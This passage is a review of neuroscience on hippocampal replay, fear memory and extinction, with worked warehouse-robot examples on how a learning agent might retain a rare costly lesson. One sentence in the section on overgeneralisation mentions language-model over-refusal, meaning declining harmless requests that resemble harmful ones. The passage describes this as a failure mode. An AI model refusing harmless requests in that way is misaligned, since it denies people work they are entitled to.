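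Ripple rates do not show what is replayed, but Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025) decoded replay content over several days in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*. Eight rats, six of them with recording electrodes, chose between the two sides of a T-shaped maze. For five days, one side gave sugar water for four seconds and the other for two. Then the two-second side began giving it for eight seconds. The rats switched to preferring that side only after a day or two with no clear preference.

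Sleep replay shifted towards the eight-second side on the last day before the new preference appeared. When the rats rested awake in a box, their replay did not shift, even after their preference had changed. If waking replay tags what sleep will replay, either the tagging happens in the maze or this task depends on something other than tagging.

Four of the recorded rats took a day longer to switch, and they provide the most interesting part of the evidence. On the first day with the eight-second reward, the reward had already changed but their sleep replay had not. It changed a day later, just before their behaviour did. So a larger reward did not automatically bring more replay. Surprise has a similar difficulty, because the reward should have been at its most surprising on that first day. (Four rats is a small number, and visits to the improved side were also increasing as the old preference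 faded, so frequency may have contributed.)

To separate reward from prediction error properly, an experiment needs rewards that stay uncertain however much the animal learns. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025) designed such a task in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*. Six rats foraged in a maze with three arms, which gave sugar water on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of visits. Entering the same arm twice in a row earned nothing. After 15 daily sessions, the researchers raised the highest probability to 87.5 per cent and lowered the lowest to 12.5 per cent, then swapped the two for the last two sessions.

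Some arithmetic shows why this works. Take a rat that has learned the original probabilities. A reward in the 75 per cent arm produces an error of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and an empty visit produces an error of −0.75. The average size of the error, ignoring its sign, is

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

Once an animal has learned how often each arm is rewarded, its prediction errors are the same average size on the 25 and 75 per cent arms. They are larger on the 50 per cent arm, where the outcome is least certain, and average half the reward's value. Replay biased towards reward should favour the 75 per cent arm, and replay biased towards prediction error should favour the 50 per cent arm.

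Roscow and colleagues fitted a Q-learning model to each rat's choices, using an update like the warehouse robot's. They then let the model replay between 1 and 100 past trials between sessions, and compared four ways of choosing them: at random, in proportion to expected reward, in proportion to recent prediction error, or always from the action with the largest average recent error. Only the last method predicted the rats' choices significantly better than a model without replay. Sampling in proportion to error did somewhat better, but not significantly. Random and reward-biased replay gave no overall improvement. The advantage of error-biased replay disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the trials, which suggests that it reflected something about how the rats learned and not just which arms they preferred.

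This is good evidence about learning but only indirect evidence about replay. The six rats chose as if the values they gave to actions had changed in a certain way between sessions, but nobody recorded from their brains. To look for replay, Roscow and colleagues recorded from three more rats, in the hippocampus and in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning the value of actions. They examined pairs of cells that became active together again during rest after the task.

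The results only partly support "surprise, not reward". Pairs of one hippocampal and one striatal cell had been most active as the rat approached an arm where it expected reward, and more so when the chance of reward was high, so they seem to encode expected reward. Pairs within the striatum had responded more to a less expected reward, as a prediction-error signal should. The preference for surprise therefore appears in the model of behaviour and within the striatum, while the link from the hippocampus looks more like a preference for places where the rat expects reward.

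Two details matter for rare dangers. One is that the winning rule averages the errors for each action. Take the robot without a wetness sensor, which valued its ramp at 0.98 after 99 deliveries for every crash. Each delivery produces an error of 0.02 and each crash an error of −1.98. Over a hundred trips the average size of the error is about 0.04, so a rule based on that average would hardly ever choose the ramp, despite the enormous error from the crash. A rule that scored each event separately would pick the crash out immediately. (Engineers have used prediction error to choose what a replay buffer returns.)

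The rule and the ripple data also differ on the sign of the error. Roscow and colleagues' rule treats outcomes that are worse than expected the same as outcomes that are better, but in Kleinman and Foster's experiment, ripples became less frequent where the outcome was worse than expected. The rule therefore predicts more replay after an unpleasant surprise, while the ripple rate suggests less. Neither experiment included anything worse for the rat than a smaller drink or none.

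### Paths not taken recently

Several experiments found that replay was biased away from frequent, rewarded behaviour. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* lists ways that replay departs from experience, including an occasional bias away from the paths an animal has just taken.

In 2010 Gupta and colleagues recorded brain activity in rats that could run either of two loops. Rats that had been running one loop for more than ten minutes still replayed the other, and they replayed it more when they had run it less. If replay simply reflected recent practice, they would have replayed it less.

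Hunger and thirst can have a similar effect. In another experiment, four rats chose freely between food and water on opposite sides of a T-shaped maze, after going without one of the two. Hungry rats mostly chose food and thirsty rats mostly chose water, but their replay shifted towards the side they wanted less. It had already shifted before they ran the maze that day, and further experience did not reverse it. So neither the day's choices nor the value of the outcome to the rat can account for the bias.

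Before each choice, rats in a maze with a changing goal tended to replay places where they had been rewarded in the past and places they had not visited recently. What they replayed did not predict where they went next.

These results make more sense if replay partly serves to maintain memories that current behaviour is not refreshing. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that replay serves to plan the next move. A rat that visits the food side all day does not need replay to remember where the food is, but forgetting the water side could harm it.

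There is some support for this in people. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After they had learned the outcome and had no action to prepare, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. The same brain may therefore select different experiences for replay at different times. This fits with *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018), a review of work mainly on rodents that found support for a role in both maintaining memories and making decisions.

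Tong and colleagues' results in rats also fit this pattern. On the day before the rats adopted the new preference, replay while they waited for their next run predicted their choice in 66 per cent of 70 trials. Replay did not reliably predict their choices when their preferences were settled. An experimenter who recorded only on settled days would conclude that replay is unrelated to planning.

A bias towards replaying neglected paths would be very useful for retaining a rare safety lesson. But the rats had visited the water side of the maze many times and were neglecting it only temporarily. This leaves open whether replay also favours a place that an animal has visited once and then avoided for good reason.

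### Weak memories and useful ones

Weak memories stand to gain the most from replay. Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018), in *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, taught 24 people the names and parts of 15 invented satellites, which belonged to three families. After a memory test, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner. The researchers recorded the pattern of hippocampal activity that each satellite evoked, and then looked for the same patterns while the volunteers rested. (Scans of this kind are too slow to show a sequence of firing, so replay here means only that a satellite's pattern came back.)

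When people rested after a memory test, the satellites they had remembered worst were replayed most. In a second session 12 hours later, people rested before the test, and they best remembered the satellites that had been replayed most. Replay seemed to favor weaker memories and to improve them, though both correlations were small, averaging −0.15 and 0.11. This fits an earlier experiment by the group with the same satellites, in which a nap most improved memory for those that people had seen least often in training.

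This finding may be compatible with the rats' greater replay of a 16-lap track than a one-lap track, although the two results seem to conflict. Schapiro and colleagues' volunteers trained until they were answering most questions correctly, and then saw every satellite another 32 times in the scanner, so they had studied even the weakly remembered satellites repeatedly. A memory may need some minimum strength before the hippocampus can replay it well, with weaker memories replayed more only above that level. That would fit both experiments, but neither tested it, and an event that happened once might fall above or below the minimum.

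Half of the volunteers slept between the sessions, and their memory for the features that a family of satellites shared improved by 14 percentage points. Their memory for the features that distinguished one satellite from another stayed about the same, while in the volunteers who stayed awake it fell by 9 points. Sleep therefore improved memory for the general pattern and may have preserved memory for the distinguishing details.

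Expected usefulness is easier to study in people than in rats, because an experimenter can tell people what will matter. In some earlier experiments, people who were told after studying that they would be tested did better on the test, but only if they slept before it. *Prioritizing Detailed Item Memories Through Post-Encoding Motivation Requires Consolidation* (Chamberlain, Shohamy and Baldassano, 2026) reports a similar study that used money as the incentive, with samples of 420 and 483 people. The volunteers saw pictures of objects in sets of four. For a third of the sets, a sign indicated that remembering the objects would earn a bonus. Some people saw the sign before each set and others saw it afterwards.

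A sign beforehand improved recognition of the objects both three minutes and a day later. A sign afterwards made no difference at three minutes but improved recognition after a day, in both samples. We would expect this pattern if some offline process can promote a memory after the event. This matters for accidents, because people often learn how serious a mistake was only after making it.

However, the benefit was small, roughly one and a half percentage points at the accuracy typical of the delayed test. It was also less consistent when the volunteers had to remember the colour of the border around each object. In the first sample, a sign afterwards had no effect at three minutes and a marginal one after a day. In the second, it helped at both delays, contrary to what Chamberlain and colleagues had predicted. The study shows that time matters, but it does not establish a role for replay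 because they did not compare sleep with wakefulness or record brain activity.

Other work has failed to find that sleep is selective at all. In *Top-down instruction outweighs emotional salience*, Kurdziel, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) showed people 100 words, half neutral and half unpleasant, and followed each with an instruction to remember or forget it. Twelve hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake, the volunteers wrote down all the words they could remember. The researchers ran the experiment online with 45 people and again in a laboratory with 53.

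In both experiments, the instruction to remember or forget a word affected recall, while emotion gave no consistent advantage. Sleep made no difference to how much people remembered or which words they kept. In the laboratory, people with more sleep spindles recalled more of the unpleasant words they had tried to remember, but only 15 of the sleepers had usable recordings. Recall was also very poor, so any effect of sleep would have been hard to detect. In the online experiment, people recalled on average about 2.6 of the 50 words they were meant to remember and 1 of the 50 they were meant to forget.

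Emotion did affect their mistakes. In the online experiment, people wrongly recalled about three times as many unpleasant decoys as neutral ones. The decoys were words they had seen only in an earlier recognition test. If this applies more widely, emotion might leave people with a sense that something bad was involved but a poorer memory of what it was.

### How much "frequent and rewarded" explains

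There is strong evidence that brains replay some experiences more than others. Even laps of the same maze on the same afternoon differ in how much they are replayed during sleep, and the differences correspond to hippocampal activity during the laps. But a rule that favoured frequent, rewarded experiences would fail to predict many of these results. Rats replayed the familiar track less in their second sleep, hungry rats did not favour the way to food, and people at rest did not favour what they knew best.

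There may be no single rule for which experiences brains replay and keep. A preference that is useful while an animal is learning a new place could be wasteful once it knows the place, and replay that helps with the next choice may not help preserve an old memory. Most of these experiments recorded from three to eight animals in a particular state, on a task that varied two or three signals at once. They can show that a signal matters under some conditions, but not yet how much it matters relative to the others, which we would need to know to make a prediction about any particular event.

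An experience that happened once and went badly might attract replay because it was surprising, because a memory formed in one go is weak, or because the animal later learned how much it mattered. But the experience wasn't repeated and brought no reward to make the animal stop, and both of these count against replay. The closest these recordings come to a single event is a track that rats ran for one lap, during which nothing bad happened to them. That track got less sleep replay than the one they ran for 16 laps, but probably more per lap.

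## How brains remember danger and safety

If consolidation simply favoured frequent, rewarded behaviour, a rat that had taken the same route to food many times and been shocked there once or twice should soon use that route again. *Hippocampal place cell remapping occurs with memory storage of aversive experiences* (Blair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that created nearly this situation. Rats ran between two corners of a rectangular maze for chocolate pellets. They could take a 2.5-metre route or a 5-metre one, and over several sessions they came to prefer the shorter. Ten minutes into a later session, the experimenters electrified an unmarked half-metre of floor in the middle of the short route.

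After one or two encounters with the shock, the rats avoided the short route for the last five minutes of the session. Two days later, with the current off, they still earned fewer pellets there than before the shock, despite a long run of earlier rewarded trips. Lasting fear is therefore the strongest evidence against the prediction that rare lessons fade, but it could persist for reasons that have little to do with replay.

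### From a shock to a lasting memory

An animal can react to a shock without forming a lasting memory of it. Blair and colleagues gave ten rats scopolamine, a drug that blocks some of the brain's acetylcholine receptors, half an hour before the session. These rats also avoided the short route immediately after the shock, and their hippocampal cells still responded to it. But two days later most of them used the short route about as much as they had before the shock. The drug also weakened their preference for the short route before any shock, so it did more than block memory storage. Place cells changed their firing patterns (remapped) more after shocks that the rats remembered than after shocks they forgot.

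The amygdala, a cluster of neurons next to the hippocampus, helps make emotional memories last. According to *The role of REM sleep theta activity in emotional memory*, damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain selectively impairs emotional memory. In healthy people, amygdala activity during an experience predicts later recall of negative and positive material, but not neutral material.

Neuromodulators, chemicals that affect how neurons respond and how readily their connections change, also influence these memories. *The hippocampus contributes to retroactive stimulus associations during trace fear conditioning* describes how both rewards and painful events strengthen memories of places by triggering the release of dopamine and norepinephrine, a close relative of adrenaline. *Evidence of an active role of dreaming in emotional memory processing* proposes that norepinephrine and the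 stress hormone cortisol may also tag an experience for further processing in sleep.

This strengthening continues after the event. *The role of the hippocampus in the consolidation of emotional memories* (Pronier, Morici and Girardeau, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers waited until training was over to alter the amygdala's input to the ventral hippocampus, the part of the hippocampus most involved in emotion. The change still affected how well the animals consolidated the unpleasant memory.

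Over the following weeks, the memory comes to depend on different cells. In rats that have learned to fear a place, the hippocampal cells that first supported the memory fall silent within two weeks, while cells in the medial prefrontal cortex mature and eventually support recall, according to *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*. Under complementary learning systems theory, the cortex can learn from a single event if the brain reinstates it often enough, and fear of a place seems to be such a case. The cortical memory may be fairly crude, though, since an animal can avoid a place without remembering the details of what happened there.

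### Do brains replay danger?

Wu and colleagues showed in 2017 that replay can include a place that an animal has visited and then avoided for good reason. They gave rats shocks in one part of a track. When the rats later approached that part, they often stopped and turned back, and just before they turned, the hippocampus replayed the path into the shock zone. Pfeiffer interprets this as replay informing a decision without determining it, since the rats then did the opposite of what they had replayed.

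Replay doesn't always favour dangerous places. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023) let four rats choose among three arms of a maze that all led to diluted condensed milk, then introduced shocks in two arms. They detected four replays before the shocks began and 98 afterwards, partly because the later period was longer but also because replay became more frequent. The replays did not favour either the shock arms or the safe one. Cells that had remapped took part in them more than cells that had not, which suggests that the hippocampus was updating its map of the whole maze. The shocks weren't rare, because the experimenters repeatedly made the rats run through the shocks.

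Evidence from sleep bears more directly on consolidation. In another experiment, rats ran back and forth along a track where a puff of air hit them at one spot, but only in one direction. During non-REM sleep afterwards, patterns of joint activity between the hippocampus and the amygdala returned, most strongly during ripples, and more strongly for the direction with the air puff than for the safe one. Rats that run back and forth cover both directions about equally often, so frequency is unlikely to explain the difference. Ripples were no more frequent than in sleep before training, so counting them would have missed the effect. But the result came from three rats, and the difference between directions was not statistically reliable when the analysis included every type of cell.

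Blocking brain activity during sleep can impair fear memories. Pronier and colleagues describe how indirectly suppressing ripples in non-REM sleep weakened mice's fear of a place where they had received shocks. Clawson, Pickup and colleagues (2021), in *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles*, taught animals to fear a visual cue. While the animals slept, they silenced the visual cortex neurons that had responded to the cue, which disrupted consolidation of the fear. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Strengthens Emotionally Charged Memories During Non-REM Phase* reports a similar result from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, where blocking signals from the amygdala disrupted retention during non-REM sleep but not during REM sleep. This does not fit well with theories that give REM sleep the main role in emotional memory.

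These experiments show that sleep contributes to fear memories, but not that it favours them over other memories. Some evidence from people suggests that it doesn't. *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep* reports that prompting people to reactivate memories while they slept improved the neutral parts of those memories after one night, but not the negative parts. Kurdziel and colleagues likewise found no consistent advantage for unpleasant words. However, unpleasant words and pictures are very different from an electric shock and may not engage the same mechanisms.

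### Replay when people face a threat

Experiments with people facing losses or shocks have mostly measured replay during waking tasks. In *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021) had 28 people choose between paths through a series of pictures. Each path's chance of ending in a shock changed over time. To keep pain from disturbing the recordings, the experimenters showed only a symbol for each outcome and delivered three randomly chosen outcomes at the end of each block. Reverse replay was stronger after a shock symbol than after a safe one, but it was not specific to the path the person had taken, so it did more than repeat the path that led to the shock.

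On trials where people had to work out the danger from what they knew about other paths, those who were most consistent at this reactivated the end of the path they were about to choose. Wu's rats had instead replayed the path they were about to avoid. Wise and colleagues suggest the difference may lie in the task, since their volunteers were planning deliberately while the rats were reacting to a nearby threat.

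Medical Xpress' *Replaying outcomes in the brain could predict whether we approach or avoid* (2023) describes a third pattern. McFadyen, Liu and Dolan asked 25 people whether to take a gamble that could send them down a path to bonus money or a path to a loss. People who went on to take the gamble tended to replay the path to the loss, while those who declined tended to replay the path to the money they were giving up. McFadyen described this as playing out the worst case, but for the people who declined, the replayed path was the good one. Both groups may more accurately be said to have replayed what their choice put at risk. McFadyen also suggested that this replay could help people remember the alternatives.

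Brains can evidently replay danger, sometimes just when it matters. Whether they replay it more than safety depends on the task and the moment. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023) is one attempt to explain why replay should include bad choices at all. None of the waking experiments tested whether replaying a danger made people or rats remember it for longer.

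### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

In 1953, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne reported the classic case of persistent avoidance. They trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal came on. Any dog that stayed where it was received a severe shock. The dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters switched off the shock.

An animal may keep avoiding a punishment that it never experiences again. This was a puzzle for theories of reinforcement, which predict that a behaviour will quickly disappear when nothing reinforces it (Gross, 2006, *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward*).

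According to two-factor theory, the dog first learns to fear the signal and then learns to jump because jumping relieves the fear. But every successful jump also exposes the dog to the signal without a shock, so the fear should fade, and the relief with it. Solomon and Wynne later suggested that a practised dog jumps too quickly for the fear to develop, which protects the fear from fading. However, if the dog feels no fear, it is unclear what relief keeps it jumping.

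Another explanation, the one in Gross's title, is that avoiding a punishment is itself rewarding. When a dog expects a shock and receives none, the outcome is better than expected, which is a positive prediction error. Once the dog fully expects to be safe, the error falls to zero and the value of jumping stops changing, so the habit doesn't decay. However, safety is rewarding only in comparison with the shock the dog would otherwise expect, so something still has to maintain that expectation.

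A third account adds that the dog expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. Each jump confirms that jumping is safe but doesn't test whether staying would bring a shock. The warehouse robot would behave in the same way without feeling any fear. After the crash it valued the ramp at about −5.4. If it keeps its values in a table and always takes the action with the highest value, it will take any route with a higher value and never update its estimate for the ramp. Even if someone fitted a non-slip surface the next day, the robot would still avoid the ramp.

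Avoidance can end, although this account alone predicts that it never will. Blair and colleagues' rats returned to the short route after more sessions without shocks. They had a good reason to try it, since it was half the distance to the same food, and a single safe trip would have begun to correct their expectation. The dogs had less reason to stop jumping, because a jump took little effort and a mistake could have been very painful.

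Persistent avoidance is weak evidence that the brain keeps replaying a danger. Pronier and colleagues note that when an animal stays away from a place, the place cells that represent it are less active, which could reduce their later reactivation. The avoidance may last mainly because the animal never returns to learn whether the place is still dangerous.

### Learning that a danger has gone

If an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone that used to come with shocks, but no longer gives the shocks, a rat gradually stops freezing when it hears the tone. This is called extinction, although the fear usually remains.

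The fear can return simply because time has passed, an effect called spontaneous recovery. It can also return when the surroundings change, which is called renewal. Suppose a rat learns to fear the tone in one box and goes through extinction in a second box that looks and smells different. Back in the first box, it will often freeze at the tone again. It may also freeze in a third box where it has never heard the tone, so the original fear carries over to new places more readily than the learning that the tone is safe.

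The usual explanation is that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first. The tone now has two meanings, and the rat uses the context to decide which applies. Spontaneous recovery fits this explanation if a later time counts as a new context. Pronier and colleagues describe direct support from the dorsal hippocampus, where extinction training suppresses the group of cells that holds the fear memory and activates another group. Manipulating either group changes whether the fear comes back, which suggests that the fear memory survives extinction.

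This asymmetry makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. An animal may die if it treats a dangerous place as safe, but may only miss a meal if it treats a safe place as dangerous.

Sleep could strengthen either the memory of danger or the memory of safety, and the evidence is mixed. In 2009 Pace-Schott and colleagues found that after people had gone through extinction with one of two feared signals, sleep helped the learning carry over to the other. Two experiments from 2013 used smells to prompt fear memories during sleep, with opposite results. Hauner and colleagues exposed sleeping people to a smell that had been in the background while they learned to associate a face with shocks, and their fear of that face decreased. When Rolls and colleagues exposed sleeping mice to a smell that had itself predicted shocks, the mice became more afraid of it. The different roles of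 the two smells may explain the opposite results, but reactivating a fear memory during sleep doesn't reliably preserve or weaken it.

### What an agent lacks, and what copying fear would cost

Animals do not have to learn that a shock is bad, because it hurts. Their amygdala and neuromodulators strengthen the memory of it, and later evidence of safety usually leaves that memory in place. A learning agent has none of these mechanisms unless someone builds them.

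The robot's updates also lack the asymmetry between fear and extinction. Suppose it sometimes tries the ramp again, as agents do when they explore, and every trip now goes well. Each safe trip has an outcome worth 6.4, as before, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that figure. After *n* safe trips the estimate is

6.4 − 11.8 × 0.9ⁿ

The robot's estimate rises above zero on the sixth trip. After that, nothing in the estimate shows that the ramp ever caused a crash, and a change of context cannot bring the lesson back.

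A designer could very roughly imitate the effect of norepinephrine by raising the learning rate for severe events. With a rate of 0.5 for the crash alone, the estimate would fall to about −47, and 21 safe trips would then bring it above zero. The lesson would last longer but still disappear. To reproduce extinction, the designer would have to store the safe trips separately from the crash and use the context to decide which memory applies. The robot could then learn that the ramp is safe when dry without concluding that it is safe when wet.

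An agent that never explores would avoid this problem, at least if it stored its values in a table. But like the dogs, it would never learn that a danger had gone.

Another drawback of fear that a designer might copy by accident is overgeneralisation, in which an animal comes to fear harmless things that resemble the danger or happened to accompany it. Pronier and colleagues describe experiments that artificially activated the cells representing a neutral place while an animal received a shock somewhere else. Reactivating those cells later made the animal freeze. Fear can evidently attach to whatever memory is active at the time, so an agent that replayed a disaster alongside unrelated experiences might also learn to avoid the wrong things. A comparable mistake in language models is over-refusal, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

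Dwelling on danger may also accompany worse decisions. In *Excessive neural replay of aversive and uncertain options predicts human irrational decision-making*, Seow, McFadyen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to choose between a gamble and a certain option, with possible outcomes including rewards and shocks. People replayed a path more strongly when its outcome was worse or less certain. This bias was greater on trials where they chose the option with the lower expected value, and the bias towards bad outcomes was greater in people with more obsessive-compulsive tendencies. The experiment can't show whether the replay caused the poor choices. In a different online task with 372 people, those who became more anxious avoided options associated with punishment even when this reduced their overall reward.

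## What theories of consolidation predict for a rare, costly event

If consolidation serves a useful function, an agent that performs it well might remember a disaster without needing anything like fear. Several theories propose what that function is. They were developed mainly to explain ordinary learning, but they are precise enough to apply to a single event.

Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver parcels by a safe path, which is worth 1, or by a shortcut down the ramp. It crashes once on the shortcut and learns a value of −100 for it. It then makes hundreds of ordinary deliveries without crashing again. Whether offline processing preserves the learned value depends on which theory the robot's designer followed.

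### Gain and need

In 2018 Mattar and Daw proposed that brains replay whichever experience would most improve future behaviour. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, describe the two quantities that set an experience's priority in this theory:

priority = gain × need

Need is how often the agent expects to be in the situation concerned, with later visits counting for less. Gain is how much better the agent would choose in that situation after the replay. To calculate it, compare the agent's choice before and after, using the updated values for both:

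gain = value of the new choice − value of the old choice

As long as the robot's stored value for the shortcut is −100, it takes the safe path. Replaying the crash would not change that choice, so the gain from replay is 1 − 1 = 0, however severe the crash was.

Now suppose that forgetting has raised the shortcut's remembered value to 1.5. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, will take the shortcut next time. Replaying the crash would restore the value of −100 and send the robot back to the safe path, so the gain is 1 − (−100) = 101. The theory therefore predicts that the robot will not replay the crash until the shortcut's remembered value passes 1, and will then replay it as a high priority. This works only if the robot has some time offline between then and its next delivery.

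An agent that sometimes tries lower-valued actions can gain from replaying a crash well before the shortcut that caused it becomes its highest-valued action. Under softmax, a common rule for choosing actions, a robot that remembers the shortcut as worth −2 might still take it about one time in 21. Replaying the crash would remove nearly all of that risk, for a gain of about 4.8.

A low need can cancel this out. If the robot seldom works near the ramp, its need might be only 0.02, which cuts the crash's priority from 101 to about 2. A trivial improvement of 0.5 to a choice with a need of 5 would then be replayed first. When the robot is at the top of the ramp, though, the need is at least 1, and the crash is replayed first. This would fit the behavior of Wu's rats, which replayed the path into the shock zone just before they turned back. A robot that has to do all its replay overnight could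 not rely on this increase in need.

### Why a forgetful agent should replay its mistakes

The disaster gets priority for replay only because the agent forgets, so the way it forgets matters. Antonov and colleagues built an agent whose remembered values drift towards the average reward it has received so far. They were trying to explain an experiment by Eldar and colleagues, in which people moved between eight pictures worth different numbers of points. Between moves, the people who planned most flexibly tended to replay their bad moves, and were then less likely to repeat them.

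Antonov and colleagues give two reasons this is sensible. First, an agent that already chooses the best action gains little from replaying it. Second, the agent keeps refreshing the values of good actions by taking them, but it gets no new experience of the actions it avoids. Forgetting pulls the values of those avoided actions toward the agent's average reward. As the agent improves, that average approaches the value of the good actions, so the bad ones come to look nearly as good. With forgetting switched off, the agent needed replay only in the first few trials.

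The same thing can happen to the warehouse robot if it does well elsewhere. Suppose its other jobs earn 2 on average, and each job closes 5 per cent of the gap between the shortcut's remembered value and that average. After *n* jobs the remembered value is

2 − 102 × 0.95ⁿ

The shortcut's estimated value passes 1 after 91 jobs and reaches about 1.5 after 104, while regular use keeps the safe path's estimate near its true value of 1. This kind of drift can make the shortcut look better than the safe path only because the robot's success elsewhere raises its average reward above 1.

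Replay also depends on the agent's model of where each action leads. Antonov and colleagues let this model fade too, until it assigned every destination the same probability. If the robot's model no longer distinguishes which of the two routes led to the crash, the robot will value each at (1 − 100) / 2 = −49.5. Replay will then give both routes the same very low value, which won't help the robot choose between them.

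When Antonov and colleagues fitted their agent to people's choices, the fitted model predicted an appreciable amount of replay for 20 people. For these people, replay raised the chance of choosing the best move by about 5 per cent on average. It made choices worse for two of them, both with very high rates of forgetting in their model of the task. Only a few points were at stake, so these results are evidence about ordinary mistakes and apply to disasters only by extension.

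### Knowing the gain in advance

The gain of 101 came from comparing the robot's faulty value of 1.5 with the true value of −100. The robot can make that comparison only if it still has the −100, either in a record of the crash or in its model of the world. If the faulty value is all it has, it will calculate a gain of 0 and carry on. Mattar and Daw's theory is therefore about when to use a memory, and assumes that something else has kept it.

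Even with the record, the calculation is demanding. Diekmann and colleagues point out that a brain would have to try out an update for every stored experience, note the benefit of each, and then replay the best one. They doubt that synapses could test these updates without being changed by them. An engineer can test updates on a copy of the network, but choosing one replay from a buffer of a million entries would take a million trial updates.

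An agent can use surprise to choose which experiences to replay, and surprise takes little computation to measure. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used brain scans to study people who had to change their choices after rewards changed, and treated the brain's response to prediction errors as a sign of which experiences would be replayed more. The paper cautions that some surprising experiences give no reason to choose differently.

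Replaying the largest errors is inefficient, but it may be an advantage when the event is a disaster. Suppose a robot once crashed on a shortcut, and the shortcut's remembered value has since drifted from −100 to −50. A greedy robot would still avoid the shortcut, so the gain from replaying the crash is 0. But the stored outcome now differs from the remembered value by 50, so a robot that replayed its largest errors would correct the drift before it affected the robot's choices, provided it still had the record of the crash.

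Diekmann and colleagues' own rule is simpler. It favours experiences that were frequent or rewarded and that are close to whatever the agent has just replayed. Replaying an experience makes it temporarily less likely to be replayed again. They tested the rule on a track of 20 positions, based on Wu's rat experiment. After 30 laps the agent received a single shock at one end, in the dark half of the track, and then stayed in the light half. Its replays still entered the shock zone, and from them it learned to head away from danger, at first only in the dark half and later in the light half too.

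The replays reached the shock zone because the agent had spent so much time in the dark half beforehand. The shock gave them no extra priority. Under this rule, a crash in a part of the warehouse that the robot had visited once would presumably get very little replay.

Mattar and Daw assumed that the agent knows its environment fully. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are uncertain about their environment, for which a replay can also be valuable because it leads the agent to find something out. In one example, an agent chooses between an option known to pay off 51 per cent of the time and one that it expects to pay off 50 per cent of the time but knows little about. The theory favours replaying the uncertain option, because the agent could exploit it for a long time if it turned out to be better.

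A robot reasoning like this might decide to test the shortcut again, even if it remembers the disaster perfectly. Suppose the shortcut would be worth 3 if somebody had repaired it, and the robot puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. The expected loss from trying it is 0.9 × 101, or about 91. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for each delivery, so the test is worthwhile if the robot expects to make at least 455 deliveries. With a discount factor of 0.99 per delivery, however, all future deliveries together count for only as much as 100 undiscounted ones, and the robot should leave the shortcut alone.

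### Storing only what is already familiar

*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* proposes a much stricter filter. Its model has a short-term and a long-term store, and treats each experience as a pattern of changes to the strengths of synapses. The short-term store accepts every pattern, but the long-term store accepts one only if its match with what the short-term store already contains exceeds a threshold. The filter is meant to protect long-term memory from noise, on the assumption that anything reliable will recur.

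On the first occasion there is nothing to match, so the gate stays shut. The experience has to recur before its short-term trace fades. Suppose a new trace stands out from the background noise by a factor of 30 and loses a tenth of its strength at every step. After 20 steps it stands out by a factor of 3.6. If the threshold is set at that level, the experience has 20 steps in which to recur, and the chance that it will is

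1 − (1 − λ)²⁰

where λ is its probability at each step. With λ = 0.25, the value in the paper's first simulation, the chance is 99.7 per cent. With λ = 0.001 it is about 2 per cent, so on average the robot would have to crash about 50 more times before two crashes came close enough together. A disaster that never recurs has no chance.

The closest biological match is how fruit flies learn about danger. They have one group of neurons for short-term memories of a smell paired with something unpleasant and another for long-term memories. Learning in the short-term group removes a brake on learning in the long-term group. Flies form a long-term memory only after repeated pairings. But Blair's rats still avoided the short route two days after encountering a shock once or twice, so this mechanism alone cannot explain lasting memories of danger in mammals.

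For rewards, the model measures the match by multiplying the reward by the network's confidence in the action it chose. Confidence can be negative if the network disfavors the action. The gate therefore opens when the agent is rewarded for an action it was already confident in. The simulations used only rewards of 0 and 1, so the effect of punishment has to be worked out from the formula.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with a confidence of 0.5, and the gate to long-term memory opens at a score of 0.125, the threshold in the simulation. A successful delivery scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and is stored, but a crash scores −100 × 0.5 = −50, far below the threshold. To store the lesson long term, the robot would have to crash again after it had already learned to lean against the shortcut. With a confidence of −0.5, for example, that crash would score (−100) × (−0.5) = 50.

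Scoring the crash as 0 instead of −100 would not help, because the learning rule multiplies every change by the reward, and a reward of 0 would leave even the short-term store unchanged.

This may be the clearest case of a design that keeps frequent, rewarded behaviour and loses a rare lesson about danger, but it is an extrapolation from a formula not designed with punishment in mind. A designer could ignore the sign of the score and use only its size, or give danger its own pair of stores, as in the fly. Either change would allow punishments to be consolidated, but they would still need to recur.

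The paper describes two circumstances that help consolidate events that are rare but recur. Experiences that come in bursts consolidate well even when the bursts are far apart, so a crash and several near misses in one week might all enter the long-term store. The long-term store can also have several compartments, each with its own gate. One compartment takes only memories that the short-term store recalls weakly. Few memories qualify, so those in this compartment are rarely overwritten.

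The robot could replay the crash offline as often as it liked, but if replays counted as repetitions, the filter would admit anything the robot replayed, including noise. The paper predicts that the hippocampus replays familiar events more than events that happened once. It also acknowledges that a sufficiently salient event should enter long-term memory after a single encounter. The model has no mechanism for this, so whether a disaster is retained depends on a component that has yet to be added.

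### Consolidating only what is predictable

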